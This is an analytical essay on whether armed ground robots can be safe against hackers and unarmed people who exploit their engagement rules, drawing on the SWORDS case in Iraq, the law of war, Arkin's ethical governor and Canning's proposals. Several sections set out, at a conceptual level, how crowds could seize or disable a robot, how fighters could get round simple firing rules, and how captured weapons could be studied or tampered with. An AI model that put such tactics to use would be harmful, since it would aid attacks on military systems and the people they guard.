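# Can an armed ground robot be safe against hackers and unarmed people who exploit its rules?

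## Armed ground robots and the two ways they can fail

An armed ground robot is a mobile or fixed ground machine that carries a weapon and has no person aboard. Armies want such machines mainly to keep soldiers away from danger. For years most military ground robots were unarmed. In *Killing Made Easy*, an essay from the early 2010s, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey put their number in the war zones of the Middle East at 6,000 to 12,000, mostly doing jobs such as bomb disposal and searching caves. By his account, the first ground robot to wound or kill anyone was the MARCbot, a small camera vehicle for looking underneath cars. One American unit loaded its MARCbots with antipersonnel mines, without official approval, and went looking for insurgents waiting in ambush in alleyways. Purpose-built armed models followed, and some are now in combat in Ukraine.

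Whoever or whatever controls a robot's gun has to tell fighters from civilians, just as a soldier on guard does. Some opponents will try to break into the robot's software or radio link. Others will use what they have learned about what its rules forbid, which takes no technical skill. They approach unarmed, hide, pretend to surrender or crowd round the machine. An opponent who studies how the robot behaves and changes tactics to suit is called an adaptive adversary.

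### The parts, and who decides to fire

The robot's sensors are usually cameras, often with infrared for night work, and sometimes laser or sonar devices. Their output may go to a classifier, software that sorts it into categories such as person, vehicle or animal. A simple robot has no classifier, so a human does the sorting by eye. The weapon sits on a motorised mount. A radio, cable or satellite link carries pictures to the operator and commands back to the robot. The operator may be nearby or in another country.

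Little of this equipment is used only in weapons. Heyns (2013) wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a report for the United Nations, that states may find autonomous weapons harder to restrict than other arms, partly because these weapons combine several technologies, many of which have other uses.

In remote operation, a person elsewhere drives the robot and fires its weapon over a communications link. When a human must approve each shot, software may find people, track them, rank them as possible targets and aim, but the gun does not fire until the operator picks a target and consents. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on these arms, places approval of each shot under "semi-autonomous"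 systems, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It also counts as autonomous those weapons that an operator only supervises and can stop. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) matched these categories to the popular phrases, with a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest.

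Supervision is weaker than it sounds, because a robot whose operator has only a veto will fire if the operator isn't paying attention, while one that needs approval for each shot will not. Sharkey, writing about armed drone crews, noted that an operator sometimes has only a very short time to veto an attack.

The categories also have no sharp boundaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, treats autonomy as a continuum with two dimensions: how specifically humans define the target by place, time and description, and how much freedom of action the machine has in pursuing it. A robotic tank ordered to guard a perimeter has more freedom of action than a fixed gun post. The same machine can be more autonomous on one mission than on another.

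One of the main military arguments for autonomy is that remote operation depends on a link to the operator. As Schmitt and Thurnher pointed out, an enemy can jam or hack that link, and a machine that relies on a distant operator cannot work without it. An autonomous gun would keep firing, but its classifier alone would have to distinguish fighters from civilians.

### What the law of war and the commander's orders require

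The law of war binds the people who deploy the robot, not the robot itself. Many of the rules on whom they may attack are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States never became a party, but Schmitt and Thurnher say that most of the treaty's rules on protecting civilians reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

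Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain related groups of fighters. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Under Article 51(3), civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who shoots at soldiers is therefore a lawful target while he does it. It is less obvious whether an unarmed man who wrestles a robot to the ground is also a lawful target.

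Article 41 protects enemy fighters who are hors de combat (out of the fight). It covers anyone who is in the other side's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is incapable of self-defence because of wounds or sickness, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also protects people whom an attacker should, in the circumstances, have recognised as out of the fight, so a commander would find it hard to defend an attack by arguing that the robot's camera could not make out raised hands.

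Article 37 of the Protocol bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by inviting and then betraying his trust that the law protects someone. The Protocol's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. Camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation remain lawful ruses, so an opponent who uses camouflage to fool a classifier breaks no rule. The ban also applies only to killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and a fighter who fakes surrender only to reach an unmanned machine and switch it off has arguably done none of these.

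Other articles put duties on the opponent. Article 44(3) requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack or, where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, at least to carry their arms openly. Article 51(7) forbids using civilians as shields. But under Article 51(8), if one side breaks the rule on shields, the other side still has the same duties to civilians.

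These articles are hard to turn into software because the treaty defines civilians only by what they are not, with an added rule for cases of doubt. Sharkey observed that a programmer can easily write an instruction not to shoot civilians, but that it works only if the computer has a precise definition of a civilian. Sensors can show that something is a human being, but not much else. When fighters don't wear uniforms, telling them from civilians depends on understanding what people intend. Schmitt and Thurnher answered that critics overlook likely advances in the technology, and that a ban could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones, though they said the machines in question still existed only as designs. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, so Sharkey's remarks on how badly computers recognised faces are out of date. His point about intention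 still holds, because a sharper picture of a man does not show what he means to do.

Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when and how its forces may use force, and they apply on top of the law. The American *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes them as a framework that combines national policy, mission needs and the law, and notes that they may put some targets off limits for diplomatic reasons. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) stresses that they can be stricter than the law but never looser. Under its model rules, soldiers may defend themselves against an attack (a "hostile act") or the threat of an imminent one ("demonstrated hostile intent"). They should give a warning where time permits, and may use force only when other means have run out, are unavailable or would not be enough.

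Much of this framework assumes a soldier whose own life is at risk. Cole and colleagues note that some national laws restrict deadly force in defence of property, and an unaccompanied robot is property. They also note that armies generally classify the rules of engagement for real operations. Secrecy gives a robot limited protection, because an opponent can send people towards it and watch how it responds.

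### Wrongful engagement and failure to engage

A robot under such rules can fail in two ways. In a wrongful engagement, it uses force against someone whom the law protects, such as a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered. In a failure to engage, it holds fire against a lawful target, who then evades, seizes or bypasses it. The Department of Defense uses a related term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Wrongful and unintended engagements largely overlap, but an operator who deliberately shoots a man with his hands up has carried out a wrongful engagement that was intended.

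A robot with a machine gun might stand beside a farm track, with no soldiers nearby and its operator a kilometre away. A man in ordinary clothes walks towards it with empty hands and keeps walking despite an order to stop from the loudspeaker. He may be a farmer who does not understand the language, an enemy soldier out of uniform who wants to surrender, or a fighter who means to tip the robot over and take its gun. The operator, watching on a screen, may not be able to tell which until the man is within arm's reach of the robot.

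If the operator has orders to hold fire on anyone who shows no weapon, the farmer and the deserter live, but the fighter takes the robot's gun. If the orders allow fire on anyone who ignores a warning and crosses a line twenty metres from the robot, the fighter dies or stays away, but the robot eventually kills a farmer or a deserter. Moving the line to ten metres or adding a second warning makes these killings rarer but the loss of the gun more common.

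Better equipment can help find a hidden weapon, such as a pistol under a shirt. But a fighter who knows the rule will come unarmed, counting on the presumption in Article 50, which favours holding fire. The robot beside the track has only a loudspeaker and a gun to deal with him. Human sentries face the same problem, but they can take him by the arm, search him or fetch someone who speaks his language. If he attacks them, he is also attacking people rather than a machine.

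A robot that never fired would never engage anyone wrongfully, but anyone could steal it. The Department of Defense directive rules out this solution in its definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive does not specify what level is acceptable.

A loose rule gives an opponent something to exploit as well. Sharkey raised the case of children forced to carry empty rifles. A robot that fires at anyone with a rifle would shoot them, and an unscrupulous enemy might want that because of the outrage it would cause. Tightening the rule to spare the children would also help any fighter who could pass for one of them.

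### Intrusion and deception

Intrusion is unauthorised access to the robot's software, data or communications link. The intruder needs a way in, which might be a radio within range, a network connection, a few minutes alone with the robot or a place in the supply chain. He also needs technical skill, or a ready-made tool from someone who has it. Deception causes the robot, or the operator watching through its cameras, to misread a person or scene. The deceiver doesn't touch the software, but he needs to get in front of the sensors and have some idea of how the robot reacts, which he can learn by watching it. Sharkey mentions British teenagers who defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

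Jamming fits neither description well. It blocks the link without entering it, and takes a transmitter but no knowledge of the robot's software.

A successful intruder may be able to steer the robot and fire its gun, while a deceiver can only trigger behaviour the robot or its operator already has. A single breach can therefore do more damage than any trick in front of the camera. Engineers can defend against intruders by encrypting a link or patching a hole in the software. But when a robot holds fire on an unarmed man who then disables it, the software has worked as its designers intended. They can only change the rule, which brings back the choice at the twenty-metre line.

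The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, named communication links, cyber threats and a lack of self-defence as the main external weaknesses of unmanned systems in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). For ground robots in combat, it saw two primary challenges, which were crossing the terrain and using force within the rules of engagement. These findings predate current software and don't establish how well a modern robot handles either challenge. But they show that the board considered using force within the rules a separate problem from keeping hackers out.

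### What "safe" can mean

People who call an armed robot safe may mean that it does not harm civilians whom the law protects, that opponents cannot carry it off or take control of it through its software, or that it reliably does what its users sent it to do, such as keeping fighters off the farm track. The Department of Defense sets requirements on all three. They include limits on unintended engagements, protection against tampering and cyber-attack, and tests of whether the weapon functions as its users expect.

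A robot can meet one requirement and miss another. If the robot beside the track is ordered to hold fire on unarmed people, it is safe for farmers but easy to capture. Once captured, it is no longer safe for farmers either, because someone else has the gun. The twenty-metre line makes the robot harder to capture but more dangerous to anyone who strays across it. Even if its sensors detected every person who approached for years without a fault, the robot could still fire at the wrong people.

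Engineers often cite a machine's accident record to argue that it is safe. The Defense Science Board reported that the accident rate of most unmanned aircraft had come to match that of crewed aircraft, thanks to better sensing, back-up flight controls, experience and revised procedures. Such a rate measures how often things go wrong from causes that happen to arise, such as bad weather and worn parts, so it doesn't show how often they would go wrong if an opponent were looking for the aircraft's weak points.

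To see the difference, suppose a robot misjudges one approach in 10,000, always when someone crawls towards it under a blanket. If twenty villagers approach each day in their usual ways, the mistake occurs about once in 500 days, which looks like a very good record. A fighter who knows about the fault can use a blanket and be misjudged every time. The low rate depended on the villagers' habits as well as on the robot. If engineers correct the fault, the fighter can look for another, and a long period without mistakes may mean only that nobody has tried to cause one.

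## An armed robot that unarmed people could seize: SWORDS in Iraq

In June 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots to Iraq under the name SWORDS, short for Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System. The American company Foster-Miller built them by adding a gun mount to the Talon, a small tracked robot that soldiers already used for bomb disposal. A soldier drove the robot and fired its gun by radio from a control unit. Sharkey gives the price as $200,000 per robot, while DefenseReview's *Armed/Weaponized Infantry Robots for Urban Warfare and Counterinsurgency Ops* gives a company figure of $230,000, a large part of it for the mount. The mount could hold machine guns, a heavy rifle, a grenade launcher or an anti-tank rocket launcher. The three robots in Iraq had the M249, a light machine gun that American infantry also carry.

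*Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006), a conference presentation by a Foster-Miller manager and an Army project officer, describes a robot that weighed about 200 pounds (90 kg), had a top speed of 2 to 5 miles an hour and ran for two to four hours on its battery. One planned job was to sit in front of a base's perimeter and watch for attackers, with the operator several hundred metres away. The presentation also advertised that two men could lift the robot into the back of a vehicle, which means that two men from the other side could do the same.

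### Three robots behind sandbags

The robots seem never to have fired at anyone. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (August 2007) found no reports of their use in combat. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a US Army officer's paper for the Naval War College, quotes an Army statement that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the gun in combat.

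One explanation for this is that a robot malfunctioned. In 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once because a gun had moved without a command. The magazine's source was Kevin Fahey, the Army's executive officer for ground combat systems. In Sharkey's version, the gun moved when soldiers first switched the robot on.

Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), a post on a military blog, corrected the story about a week later. Fahey told the blog that the robots were still deployed. Foster-Miller admitted three uncommanded movements but said that all came before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third case, testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, until the motor overheated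 and shut off, and the robot slid downhill. The company said it had since duplicated the wiring and double-soldered the joints.

The Army kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior leaders thought combat missions too risky, a Foster-Miller executive told Magnuson in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Fahey told a robotics conference that the turret had moved by itself, though the gun had never fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Almost a decade later, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* reported instead that the chassis moved during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. It remains unclear which part moved and when. Foster-Miller had an interest in dating the movement early, since that meant it had already fixed the faults, but neither its account nor Magnuson's later one places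 the movement in Iraq. The Army also had a requirement for 80 more robots but never funded it.

The other explanation is a joke by American special forces, first published in *Defense Review* and repeated by Sharkey, that SWORDS was the "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle". Fighters would hide until the robot rolled by, tip it over and take its gun and ammunition. The tipping is plausible, since in *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, Charles Dean of Foster-Miller conceded that the machine gun raised the robot's centre of gravity and that careless driving on uneven ground could turn it over. The robot carried 320 rounds, according to *Defense Review*.

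But the three robots were in Iraq, where there were no Taliban, and the remark describes what soldiers expected to happen. Kent (2012), a contractor's slides for an arms-industry conference titled *“Taliban Resupply Vehicle” To “Terminator”*, calls the claim that the enemy had ever captured an armed American robot an "Urban Legend", but gives no evidence. Insurgents in Iraq did obtain other unmanned equipment. Singer (2009) reports that two American-made Raven drones were found in their caches in 2008. He also describes a unit that lost a drone and never recovered it, although a sticker on it offered a reward in Arabic for its return.

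Even if Kent is right, the lack of captures is weak evidence of how easy SWORDS was to steal, because thieves had almost no chance of reaching a robot that sat under sandbags in an American position.

### What a lone robot can do about a crowd

Suppose that the Army had used SWORDS as planned, in front of a base, and that six people with empty hands had walked up to it from different sides. The operator might begin with a warning. *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions* (Dubiel, 2008), an article from the Army's news service, reports that MAARS, the robot Foster-Miller built to replace SWORDS, has a loudspeaker and a siren and can fire warning shots over people's heads. A spoken warning takes a few seconds and hurts nobody, but it is useless against people who don't understand it. Warning shots are riskier because the falling bullets could hit someone. If the crowd keeps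 coming after a warning and nothing happens, everyone watching learns that they can ignore the next warning too.

MAARS can also fire rubber projectiles, sponge rounds, smoke and tear gas, and its maker's page, QinetiQ's *MAARS® weaponized robot*, adds lasers that dazzle people and sounds that drive them off. An operator can use these to push back someone whose intentions are unclear. But a rubber round can blind a person at close range, and gas drifts into nearby houses. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans tear gas as a method of warfare, so commanders can't routinely use it to protect equipment. The MAARS that AFCEA describes carries only four grenade rounds, which a crowd could endure, especially if it came back with goggles and wet scarves.

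Withdrawing the robot would give up its post but keep the gun from the crowd, if the robot got away. At full speed, SWORDS moved at about the pace of a slow jog. Most healthy adults can sprint faster than even the related Talon model that Dubiel's article claims could easily outrun humans at 7 miles an hour. The operator would have to reverse using a camera, and could hit somebody or roll the robot over. The crowd could block the retreat just by standing behind the robot. SWORDS also couldn't cover its own retreat with gunfire, because its gun mount had no stabiliser and the Army had made the designers disable firing on the move.

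Soldiers called to help the robot can search a man or lead him away, but they then face the danger that the robot was meant to spare them. Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who worked on requirements for such robots at the Army's Fort Benning in Georgia, told AFCEA that armed robots might endanger more lives because troops would have to protect them. Troops can't leave a disabled robot behind because the enemy could take its gun. The soldier controlling the robot can't use his own weapon at the same time, so the squad has one fewer rifle in use.

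Soldiers may also arrive too late to protect the robot. One in full kit might need two or three minutes to cover 400 metres, longer than it takes to tip a robot over. In towns, concrete and steel weaken the radio signal, so, as Shay points out, the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards. That puts help closer, but it also lets the crowd reach the operator. Soldiers who rush in may shoot the wrong person, and fighters can use the robot as bait for an ambush.

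Locking the weapon poses the least risk to bystanders. The operator of SWORDS already had to follow a set sequence to arm and fire it, and could cut the robot's power remotely. According to QinetiQ, MAARS works only while it receives coded instructions. Such locks stop a stranger from firing the gun through the robot's electronics, but the M249 on SWORDS was an ordinary infantry weapon. Someone who unbolted it would have a working machine gun unless the lock disabled the gun itself, such as by blocking the firing pin. Even then, he would have the ammunition. A locked robot also can't serve as a guard, so a crowd that could trigger the lock with a false alarm could open a gap in the perimeter without touching the robot.

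An army could instead fit a charge that destroys the robot when someone seizes it. This would keep the gun from the enemy, but the army would lose the robot, and the blast could kill the people holding it and anyone who had come to look. A smaller charge that only melts the gun's working parts would be less dangerous, but still too dangerous to set off when a child is on top of the robot. If the crowd learns what triggers the charge, it can make the army blow up its own robots, most easily by sending someone whose death would embarrass the army.

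Only firing could stop all six people at once, provided the gun could reach them. According to Dean and Zecca, the gun turned 30 degrees to either side of the front, while AFCEA gives 20 degrees. Even the larger figure covers only a sixth of the circle around the robot, so the operator would have to turn the whole machine to shoot at someone behind it. MAARS removed this weakness with a turret that turns all the way round.

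MAARS did impressively against armed opponents in experiments at Fort Benning in late 2008. Soldiers playing the enemy sent out teams to find and destroy the robots, and Dean says that the operators "killed" every team. But the experiments used no live ammunition, Dean was selling the robot, and England cautioned that these were not rigorous tests. More importantly for the six people, the operators could shoot the enemy teams on sight, which they could not do with an unarmed crowd.

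It also makes a mistake more likely. Shay argued that a robot's cameras show less detail and a narrower view than the human eye sees, and that an operator near the fighting must watch both his surroundings and the screen. Machine-gun bullets travel well past the person they are aimed at. A crowd that expects fire can approach from behind or put children in front.

Shay recommended leaving guns off robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. An unarmed robot can't shoot back, but anyone who tips it over gets only a tracked vehicle with a camera, not a gun.

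### When taking a robot counts as fighting

The operator may aim at one of the six only if that person is a fighter or has lost a civilian's protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. *Additional Protocol I* does not define that phrase. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that oversees the Geneva Conventions, published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which is influential but binds no state. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it passes all three of its tests.

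To meet the threshold of harm, the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. It does not require a weapon, since the guidance counts unarmed sabotage and the capture of military equipment. Tipping over a guard robot and taking its machine gun would meet the threshold.

There must also be direct causation, which under the guidance means that the act causes the harm in a single step or is part of a coordinated operation that causes it directly. A man who wrenches the gun off its mount meets this test, as does a friend who blocks the camera for him under a common plan, but the shopkeeper who sold them the spanner does not.

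The last test, belligerent nexus, is the difficult one for a robot's operator. The act must be designed to support one side in the conflict by harming the other. Under the guidance, for example, stealing military equipment for private use fails this test, even though the army still loses the equipment. Purpose is judged from the person's conduct and the circumstances, not from their private thoughts.

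| Person at the robot | Direct harm to the army | Meant to help one side | Direct participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian taking the gun for insurgents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief who wants to sell the battery | Yes | No | No |
| Vandal who smashes the camera | Yes | Depends on why | Unclear |
| Child climbing on it for fun | Possibly | No | No |
| Passer-by who knocks it over | Possibly | No | No |

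The operator sees each of these people on the screen as someone with no visible weapon who touches the robot, and then the picture shakes or goes dark. In *By Air or by Land*, Zhu and Johnson consider a person who knocks over a robot in the street and who might be attacking it or might just be late for work. They expect an operator or an algorithm to judge this less accurately than a soldier on the spot would, and they doubt that a machine has any right of self-defence.

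Waiting would help the operator tell some of these people apart, because the passer-by walks on and the child gets bored. But the thief and the insurgents' helper both reach for the bolts, and by then the operator may have only seconds to act, and the robot may be lying on its side with its gun pointing at the ground. Knowing that the person is a child doesn't settle whether the operator may shoot, because under the guidance even children and adults acting under duress can lose protection if they take a direct part in hostilities. A member of an armed group whose continuing job is to fight can be attacked even when he isn't touching the robot, but without a uniform he looks like everyone else.

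Anyone who fails the three tests may still be committing a crime, and soldiers can use force to stop him, but only under the stricter rules for policing, which reserve deadly force mainly for threats to life. A thief with a battery doesn't pose such a threat, but someone who takes the machine gun and turns it on people clearly does. Soldiers who hold fire at the start may therefore only delay the shooting until they face a loaded M249.

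Military lawyers have criticized the guidance on several grounds. Michael Schmitt argued in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) that its tests are too narrow. In his view, an act that strengthens one side should count as direct participation even if it does the other no immediate harm. He also thought it enough for an act to be designed either to support one side or to harm the other, where the guidance requires both. This change would matter most for the vandal, who could become a target for smashing the robot's camera out of hatred for foreign troops, even if he supports no armed group. The thief would probably stay protected because he only wants to sell the battery. Schmitt's wording would cover more of the people who mean to hurt the army, but the operator would still have to know their motives.

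The guidance also says that force against a lawful target should not go beyond what is necessary in the circumstances, so soldiers who can safely capture an unarmed man should not kill him. W. Hays Parks, a former US Defense Department lawyer, rejected this in a 2010 article, arguing that the law of war contains no such limit and that the Red Cross had exceeded its mandate and expertise. Soldiers standing next to the robot could grab the insurgents' helper, so the disagreement could decide whether he lives. A robot alone cannot capture him. Parks's view would let its operator fire at once, but the Red Cross's view would still require the operator to consider whether a warning or a rubber round would be enough. This is a strong reason to equip the robot to give warnings or fire rubber rounds before sending it out.

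### What a captor could do with the robot

Someone who stole the robot could use its gun immediately, but using the rest of the robot would take more work. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) included among their worries about future autonomous weapons that enemies might capture them, hack them and turn them on American forces. They also complained that, apart from one sentence on privacy, the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 mentioned no risks from robots.

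A soldier made the decisions for SWORDS, so a captor would have found little software to repurpose. To drive the robot, the captor would have needed its control unit or the skill to replace its radio with his own. That would have been a lot of effort for a vehicle that ran for a few hours at walking pace, since he could fire the gun by hand.

An autonomous weapon would be more valuable to capture. Someone who had one could spend weeks copying its memory and trying changes until one worked. He might change which people the classifier selects as targets, or he might leave the software alone and study when the robot holds fire, then use what he learns against every other robot of the same type. The second approach is easier because he doesn't have to get the robot back into service, and the army may not notice until the next crowd arrives knowing exactly how close it can come. If flaws in the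 robot let someone take it over remotely, he wouldn't need to steal one.

Captured radio codes are a further danger if other robots share them. Engineers can give each robot its own codes and store them in a chip that erases itself when someone opens the casing. They can also encrypt the targeting software and keep the key in that chip. An accidental wipe makes extra work for a technician but, unlike an accidental explosion, injures nobody, so the army can set the chip to erase itself at the slightest interference. Erasing the chip protects the codes and software, but someone could still carry off the machine gun.

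## Rules written for armed robots and how an enemy could use them

A soldier decided when SWORDS fired, but the designers of an autonomous weapon have to decide in advance what it may shoot at and write those rules into its software. Two American proposals from the 2000s show how they might do this. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a filter that checks every shot before the gun fires. John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, wanted robots to attack weapons on their own but leave attacks on people to human operators.

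### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's team, which had US Army funding, named the filter an "ethical governor" after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the motors that carry it out. It can allow a proposed shot, change how the robot takes it, or block it, but it does not choose targets.

The governor works from a list of constraints, which are logical statements that are true or false at a given moment. Some are prohibitions. One in the prototype forbids the robot to fire while it has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark. Others are obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor keeps the law of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement in a short-term memory, which changes with each mission.

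When the robot's control software proposes a shot, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need and that someone has assumed responsibility.
2. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It does this afresh for every proposed action.
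3. It checks whether the robot is sure enough of what the target is. The sensors give each candidate a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. If λ is below a threshold, τ, which is fixed before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it may try to get a better look.
4. It tests every active prohibition. If even one is true, it blocks the shot.
5. It tests the obligations. At least one must be true, so it isn't enough that the law permits the shot. The robot's orders must also require it.
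6. It looks for the weapon and firing position that would stop the target with the least death and damage, leaving out any that would break a prohibition. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it blocks the shot.

When the governor blocks a shot, it reports which constraint it applied, and the robot continues its mission. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies him as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

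The team tested the governor on a simulated armed drone rather than a ground robot. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, but the blast could still kill the people in the taxi.

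These runs suggest that the logic works when it is given correct facts, but they don't show whether a robot could get the facts right, which the design assumes. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. Sharkey called the governor a set of complicated if-then statements and asked how a robot would tell a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards. The simulated soldiers also knew nothing about the governor. A real commander who knew about it would exploit its rules by holding more meetings in cemeteries.

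### Canning's robots that shoot at weapons

Canning (2009) was worried about cost. At the time, an operator had to approve each shot to avoid killing someone by accident, so every armed robot needed its own operator and using large numbers of them was impractical. In *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, Canning recalled a September 2003 meeting at which Navy engineers and government lawyers discussed what it would take to build robots that decide for themselves when to fire.

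In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 slide presentation, Canning proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". His robot would search for weapons, recognise them and warn anyone holding one that the robot was about to destroy it. That person could then drop the weapon and live. If he didn't, the robot might drive him off with non-lethal devices before destroying the weapon. To attack a person, such as an enemy commander, an operator would switch the robot to remote control.

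Canning pointed out that navies already used machines of this kind. The CAPTOR mine listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it heard a target. But weapons are far easier to single out at sea than on land. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said in a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, that a large metal object under water is a military submarine and not a hospital or a school. On land, a rifle looks like many other things and is usually in somebody's hands. Sharkey objected that a robot could seldom aim at the weapon without also aiming at its owner.

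Canning's slides quote an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations soldiers could target a man, his gun or both, and "legally there's no difference". The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) concluded that a robot could therefore shoot at a rifle without human approval, and that if the man holding it died, he would count as collateral damage.

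Burton's remark fits a fighter, whom soldiers may attack anyway, but not a shepherd who keeps an old rifle for wolves, because neither he nor his rifle is a military objective. To treat the shepherd lawfully, the robot has to tell him from a fighter, which is the judgement Canning hoped to avoid. Canning's rule would still save anyone who hears the warning, understands it and puts the gun down in time.

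*Target profiles* (2020), a later paper from the British non-profit organisation Article 36, recommended turning a similar limit into law by having states prohibit autonomous systems that would target people. Canning offered his restriction to make the wide use of autonomous weapons acceptable, whereas Article 36 wanted to keep some of them from being built. The two approaches could conflict over a robot that shoots at rifles, because its official target is an object but it kills people.

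### A robot that need not protect itself

Arkin argues for armed robots partly because soldiers may shoot out of fear. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man has a bomb may fire because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait because its commander can sacrifice it. In NHPR's *Weighing The Good And The Bad Of Autonomous Killer Robots In Battle*, a 2016 radio report, Arkin said that robots can "assume far more risk on behalf of a noncombatant" than any sane human would.

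He supports his view of soldiers with a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's office, in which about 10 percent of the soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, which included damaging property needlessly and hitting or kicking people. Those who were very angry were nearly twice as likely to report it. The survey is good evidence that emotions matter, but it doesn't count civilians whom frightened soldiers shot by mistake, whose deaths an expendable robot might prevent. Sharkey replied that a robot can't feel sympathy either, and that the army would do more good by spending the money on training and monitoring its troops.

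Arkin's argument works best when only the robot is at stake. But a captor may also get a machine gun that he can fire by hand, as SWORDS showed, and if the robot guards a gate, he may get through the gate. In these cases, a robot that gives a stranger the benefit of the doubt puts other people at risk, such as those asleep behind the gate or nearby villagers whom the captor might shoot.

Let *p* be the chance that the stranger is an attacker, and *h* the number of people who die if an attacker gets the robot. If the robot holds fire, an average of *p* × *h* people die. If it fires, the chance that it kills an innocent person is 1 − *p*. Holding fire therefore leads to fewer deaths on average, not counting the attacker's, as long as *p* is below 1/(1 + *h*).

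If only equipment is at stake, *h* is zero and the robot should hold fire whenever there is any chance that the stranger is innocent, as Arkin says. If a stolen gun kills one person on average, holding fire is still better unless at least half of such strangers are attackers. But if an attacker would kill forty people asleep behind the gate, firing becomes the better choice once more than one such stranger in 41 is an attacker. The chance *p* will also rise once attackers learn that the robot lets strangers through, because more of them will come.

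The law doesn't let a commander shoot presumed civilians just because a calculation favours it. But the calculation shows when he will be under pressure to loosen the rules, and it suggests he should keep soldiers between the robot and anything valuable.

Owners may also refuse to give up an expensive machine. In his Carnegie Council talk, Scharre asked what the US Navy should do if an enemy boarded the Sea Hunter, a $20 million ship that can sail without a crew. China had already seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, though it returned it after a protest. A robot has no instinct to protect itself, but its owner can easily program it to do so. Canning expected armed robots to draw fire and wanted them to "kill the source".

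### Four rules and how to get round them

Suppose that an army gives its robot a rule much simpler than Arkin's governor and that the enemy knows what it is.

A robot that fires only at armed people is safe for most farmers and children, and it only has to recognise objects, which cameras do fairly well. Fighters would respond by walking past it unarmed. One of them might bury the weapons on the far side of the robot at night, or carry them past in a sack of grain, and the others could follow the next day with empty hands. Scouts, messengers and anyone who has come to steal the robot's gun don't need weapons at all. The rule still puts the enemy at some risk, because his fighters are defenceless while they pass and soldiers may find the buried rifles.

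If the robot may fire only when someone fires on it, the shepherd can carry his rifle past it without being shot, but so can an enemy fighter. The fighter can choose the time, range and weapon for the first shot, and if he uses an anti-tank rocket, that shot may destroy the robot. He can also attack without shooting, by throwing a wet blanket over the camera. Ordinary rules of engagement don't make soldiers wait until they are fired on. The rule might suit a cheap robot that serves as an alarm for soldiers close behind it, but it would be a poor rule for one that has to hold a post alone.

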